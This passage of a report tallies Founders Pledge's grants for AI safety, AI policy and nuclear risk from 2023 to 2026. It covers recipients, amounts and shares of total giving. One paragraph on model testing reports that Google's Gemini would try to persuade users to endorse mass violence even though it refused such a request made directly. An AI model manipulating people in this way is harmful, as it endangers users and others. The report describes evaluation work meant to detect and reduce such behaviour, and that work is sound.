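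Subtracting the 2025 figures leaves about $2.7 million received and $1.9 million granted by the end of 2024. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* has higher figures, $5.1 million and $2.1 million, but does not give the period they cover. If the later report is right, they can't be for 2024 alone, and they may be running totals that include the first months of 2025.

### The AI share of the 2025 grants

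| Recipient | Amount | What the money paid for | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $250,000 | Talks on AI policy between experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | AI |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI combined with biology | AI |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | A government placement in AI and biosecurity | AI |
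| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on AI that matches or exceeds human ability | AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy (ACONA) | $100,000 | Teaching arms control negotiators about AI | AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 news stories on AI and one journalist's salary for a year | AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials based on US–China talks about AI | AI |
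| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on how to end a nuclear war | Nuclear |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks | Nuclear |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Talks between nuclear experts from rival countries | Nuclear |

The seven AI grants total $990,000, or 59% of the money. The amounts come from Founders Pledge, but the grants were sorted by subject to calculate these figures.

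The 59% figure includes every grant with AI as a main subject. It leaves out the $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war, which covers AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation as a side topic. Including that project would raise the AI share to 83%. Three of the included grantees are also borderline, since INHR and the Institute for Progress work on AI together with biology, and ACONA mainly teaches arms control. Leaving out all three would lower the share to 32%.

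About $640,000 of the AI money paid for "Track II" dialogue, or unofficial talks between experts and former officials from different countries. The CNAS talks, for example, involve three places that make much of the equipment and many of the chips needed for advanced AI but have no standing forum for discussing its risks. Another $250,000 went to policy expertise and $100,000 to journalism. None of the ten grants paid for technical safety research, meaning testing AI systems or making them behave safely.

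That fits the fund's original plan, in which the managers chose international stability as a special focus because they thought it affected several of the biggest risks. Small grants can also make a large difference in this field. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that unofficial diplomacy involving the US gets only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. The fund's six grants for dialogue in 2025, including the nuclear ones, came to about $930,000.

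### The move into testing AI models in 2026

The fund's first AI grants of 2026 were more technical. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five, worth about $1.16 million in total:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people. The EU AI Office needs such tests to enforce the EU's rules for advanced models.
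- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable.
- Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions.

Founders Pledge says the fund directed over $1 million to these projects, but according to its footnotes, $200,000 of that came from members. The fund therefore paid about $965,000, or 13% of what it had available in December. Most of the money from late 2025 would still have been unspent in the summer unless the fund also made large grants for other risks.

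About two-thirds of the $1.16 million went to testing. Tests can make a model safer by leading its developer to change it. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

### Larger grants from other donors

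The fund's researchers also find projects for wealthy donors to fund directly. These "advised grants" have often been much larger than any of the fund's own grants. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three of them separately from the fund's own grants. Hannah Yang, the research team's communications lead, describes two of the three, along with a large grant from 2022, in a list of the organisation's biggest grants.

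| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | October 2023 | $3,000,000 | Preventing the misuse of biotechnology | Outside donors |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Committed 2023, listed January 2024 | $2,504,000 | Stopping a nuclear conflict from escalating | Outside donors |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | 2022 | $1,860,000 | Studying new military technologies, including AI | Probably mostly donors other than the fund |
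| Pacific Forum | September 2023 | $200,000 | US–China nuclear talks | Outside donors |

The Berkeley grant is the hardest to classify. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* says the lab's funding includes some grants from the GCR Fund. But the fund cannot have paid the whole $1.86 million, because it had granted about $1.9 million by the end of 2024 and $322,170 of that was for 2023, which leaves less than $1.6 million for all other years.

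The four grants total about $7.6 million, more than twice what the fund granted through 2025. They can be added to the fund's total without double counting, except for whatever the fund gave to Berkeley.

Some of the money from the advised grants probably passed through Founders Pledge's own accounts, so adding these grants to its overall grant total would count that money twice. Founders Pledge lists grants of £2.6 million (about $3.2 million) in 2023 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which developed the idea for IBBIS, and £2.1 million (about $2.7 million) in 2024 to Carnegie. These amounts are close to those of the two largest advised grants.

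Other grants mix the fund's money with that of individual donors. Six members and the fund together gave $550,000 to launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes. In December 2024 Founders Pledge began arranging another $300,000 from a group of donors and the fund for Carnegie's work on US–China competition in AI. Founders Pledge also co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which chose 12 projects totaling $5.44 million in its first round. Several funders share that cost, so Founders Pledge should get credit only for its part. The consortium awarded the Inter Mediate grant in the table for 2025.

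### Members' own gifts

Most of the giving falls outside the GCR Fund and the advised grants. In 2023, members and other donors granted $30.3 million to charities working on global risks, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Only $9.2 million went to recommended charities. The GCR Fund's grants that year were about 1% of the $30.3 million.

The annual accounts name the largest recipients. Five of those in 2023 work mainly on AI safety:

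| Recipient in 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | £2.30 million |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | £2.25 million |
| FAR AI | £1.43 million |
| Center for AI Safety | £1.13 million |
| Redwood Research | £0.75 million |
| Total | £7.86 million (about $9.8 million) |

This is nearly a third of the money for global risks that year, and much of it supported technical research. GrantExec's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists a $1.85 million grant from the US arm to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. That is more than the GCR Fund gave away in all of 2025. The team tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR.

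In 2024, the US arm of Founders Pledge gave about $4.2 million, or 16% of its giving, to eight AI safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research, MATS, the Safe AI Forum, the AI Objectives Institute, FAR AI, METR and the Alignment Research Center. Kindora's *Founders Pledge* lists these grants, taken from the US arm's tax return. Kindora dates them 2025, but the assets on the same page match the 2024 return.

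Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, probably gave most of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for him and other donors to make, and publishes the donor's name beside each one. In its 2024 round, the amounts of new money it recommended that Tallinn give to five of the eight organisations match the tax return to the dollar. These five grants total $2.55 million, including $1,096,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $584,000 for MATS. Founders Pledge also thanked Tallinn as one of its major supporters in 2022.

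The five matching amounts do not prove that Tallinn used a Founders Pledge account, but they are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If he did use one, Founders Pledge handled the payments, but the recipients were chosen through another organisation's process. The money would also be poor evidence that the typical member cares about AI safety.

Adding up the AI grants identified so far gives a minimum for the period since 2023.

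| Grants for AI safety and policy | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2023: five large recipients in the accounts | $9.8 million |
| 2024: eight recipients in the US tax return | $4.2 million |
| Carnegie's project on AI competition | $0.3 million |
| 2025: the GCR Fund's seven AI grants | $1.0 million |
| First half of 2026: the fund and members | $1.2 million |
| Total (calculated) | about $16 million |

The real total must be higher, because this one leaves out everything before 2023, smaller grants in 2023 and members' own gifts in 2025. It also leaves out money for organisations that work on AI along with other risks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which received £1.5 million through Founders Pledge in 2024.

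### Compared with climate and with all giving

Founders Pledge reports that members granted almost $298 million to charities in 2025. The GCR Fund's grants equal about 0.6% of that total. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* puts climate grants that year at nearly $40 million, over 20 times the GCR Fund's grants. In December 2025, one climate group, DEPLOY/US, received $23 million, more than twice what the GCR Fund had ever raised.

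Much of climate's lead comes from a few people, including the donors of the $40 million and $50 million gifts in 2024 and 2025, so that lead is weak evidence of what most members prefer.

The 0.6% also understates giving to catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* puts contributions to the whole programme at $10.8 million in 2025, including gifts to the Patient Philanthropy Fund and direct gifts to recommended charities. About $8.3 million of this went into the GCR Fund. Even if the remaining $2.5 million or so all reached charities within the year, adding it to the GCR Fund's own grants would give a total of only $4.2 million, or 1.4% of the $298 million.

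But that calculation leaves out gifts to charities outside the recommended list, which made up about 70% of the money for global risks in 2023. The $30.3 million given for global risks that year equaled about 24% of all the grants in the group's accounts, although some of it may have reached charities by other routes. One year is too little to estimate the share in 2025, especially if one donor gave much of the money, but it shows that the total can be many times what the fund grants.

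### Money earned from AI and money spent on AI risk

A large share of pledges, including David Silver's, comes from the AI industry, but this does not show which causes will receive the money. If an AI company founder owes $10 million on a pledge and gives it all to malaria charities, the donated total rises by $10 million and spending on AI risk does not change.

Donors from other industries also fund work on AI. Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, co-founder of the advertising company Criteo, supported the GCR Fund because he thought advanced AI and growing tensions between countries made this decade decisive.

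If members in the AI industry eventually paid all of the roughly $4.5 billion they have pledged, even 1% of it would provide about $45 million for reducing AI risk, nearly three times the total AI grants identified since 2023.
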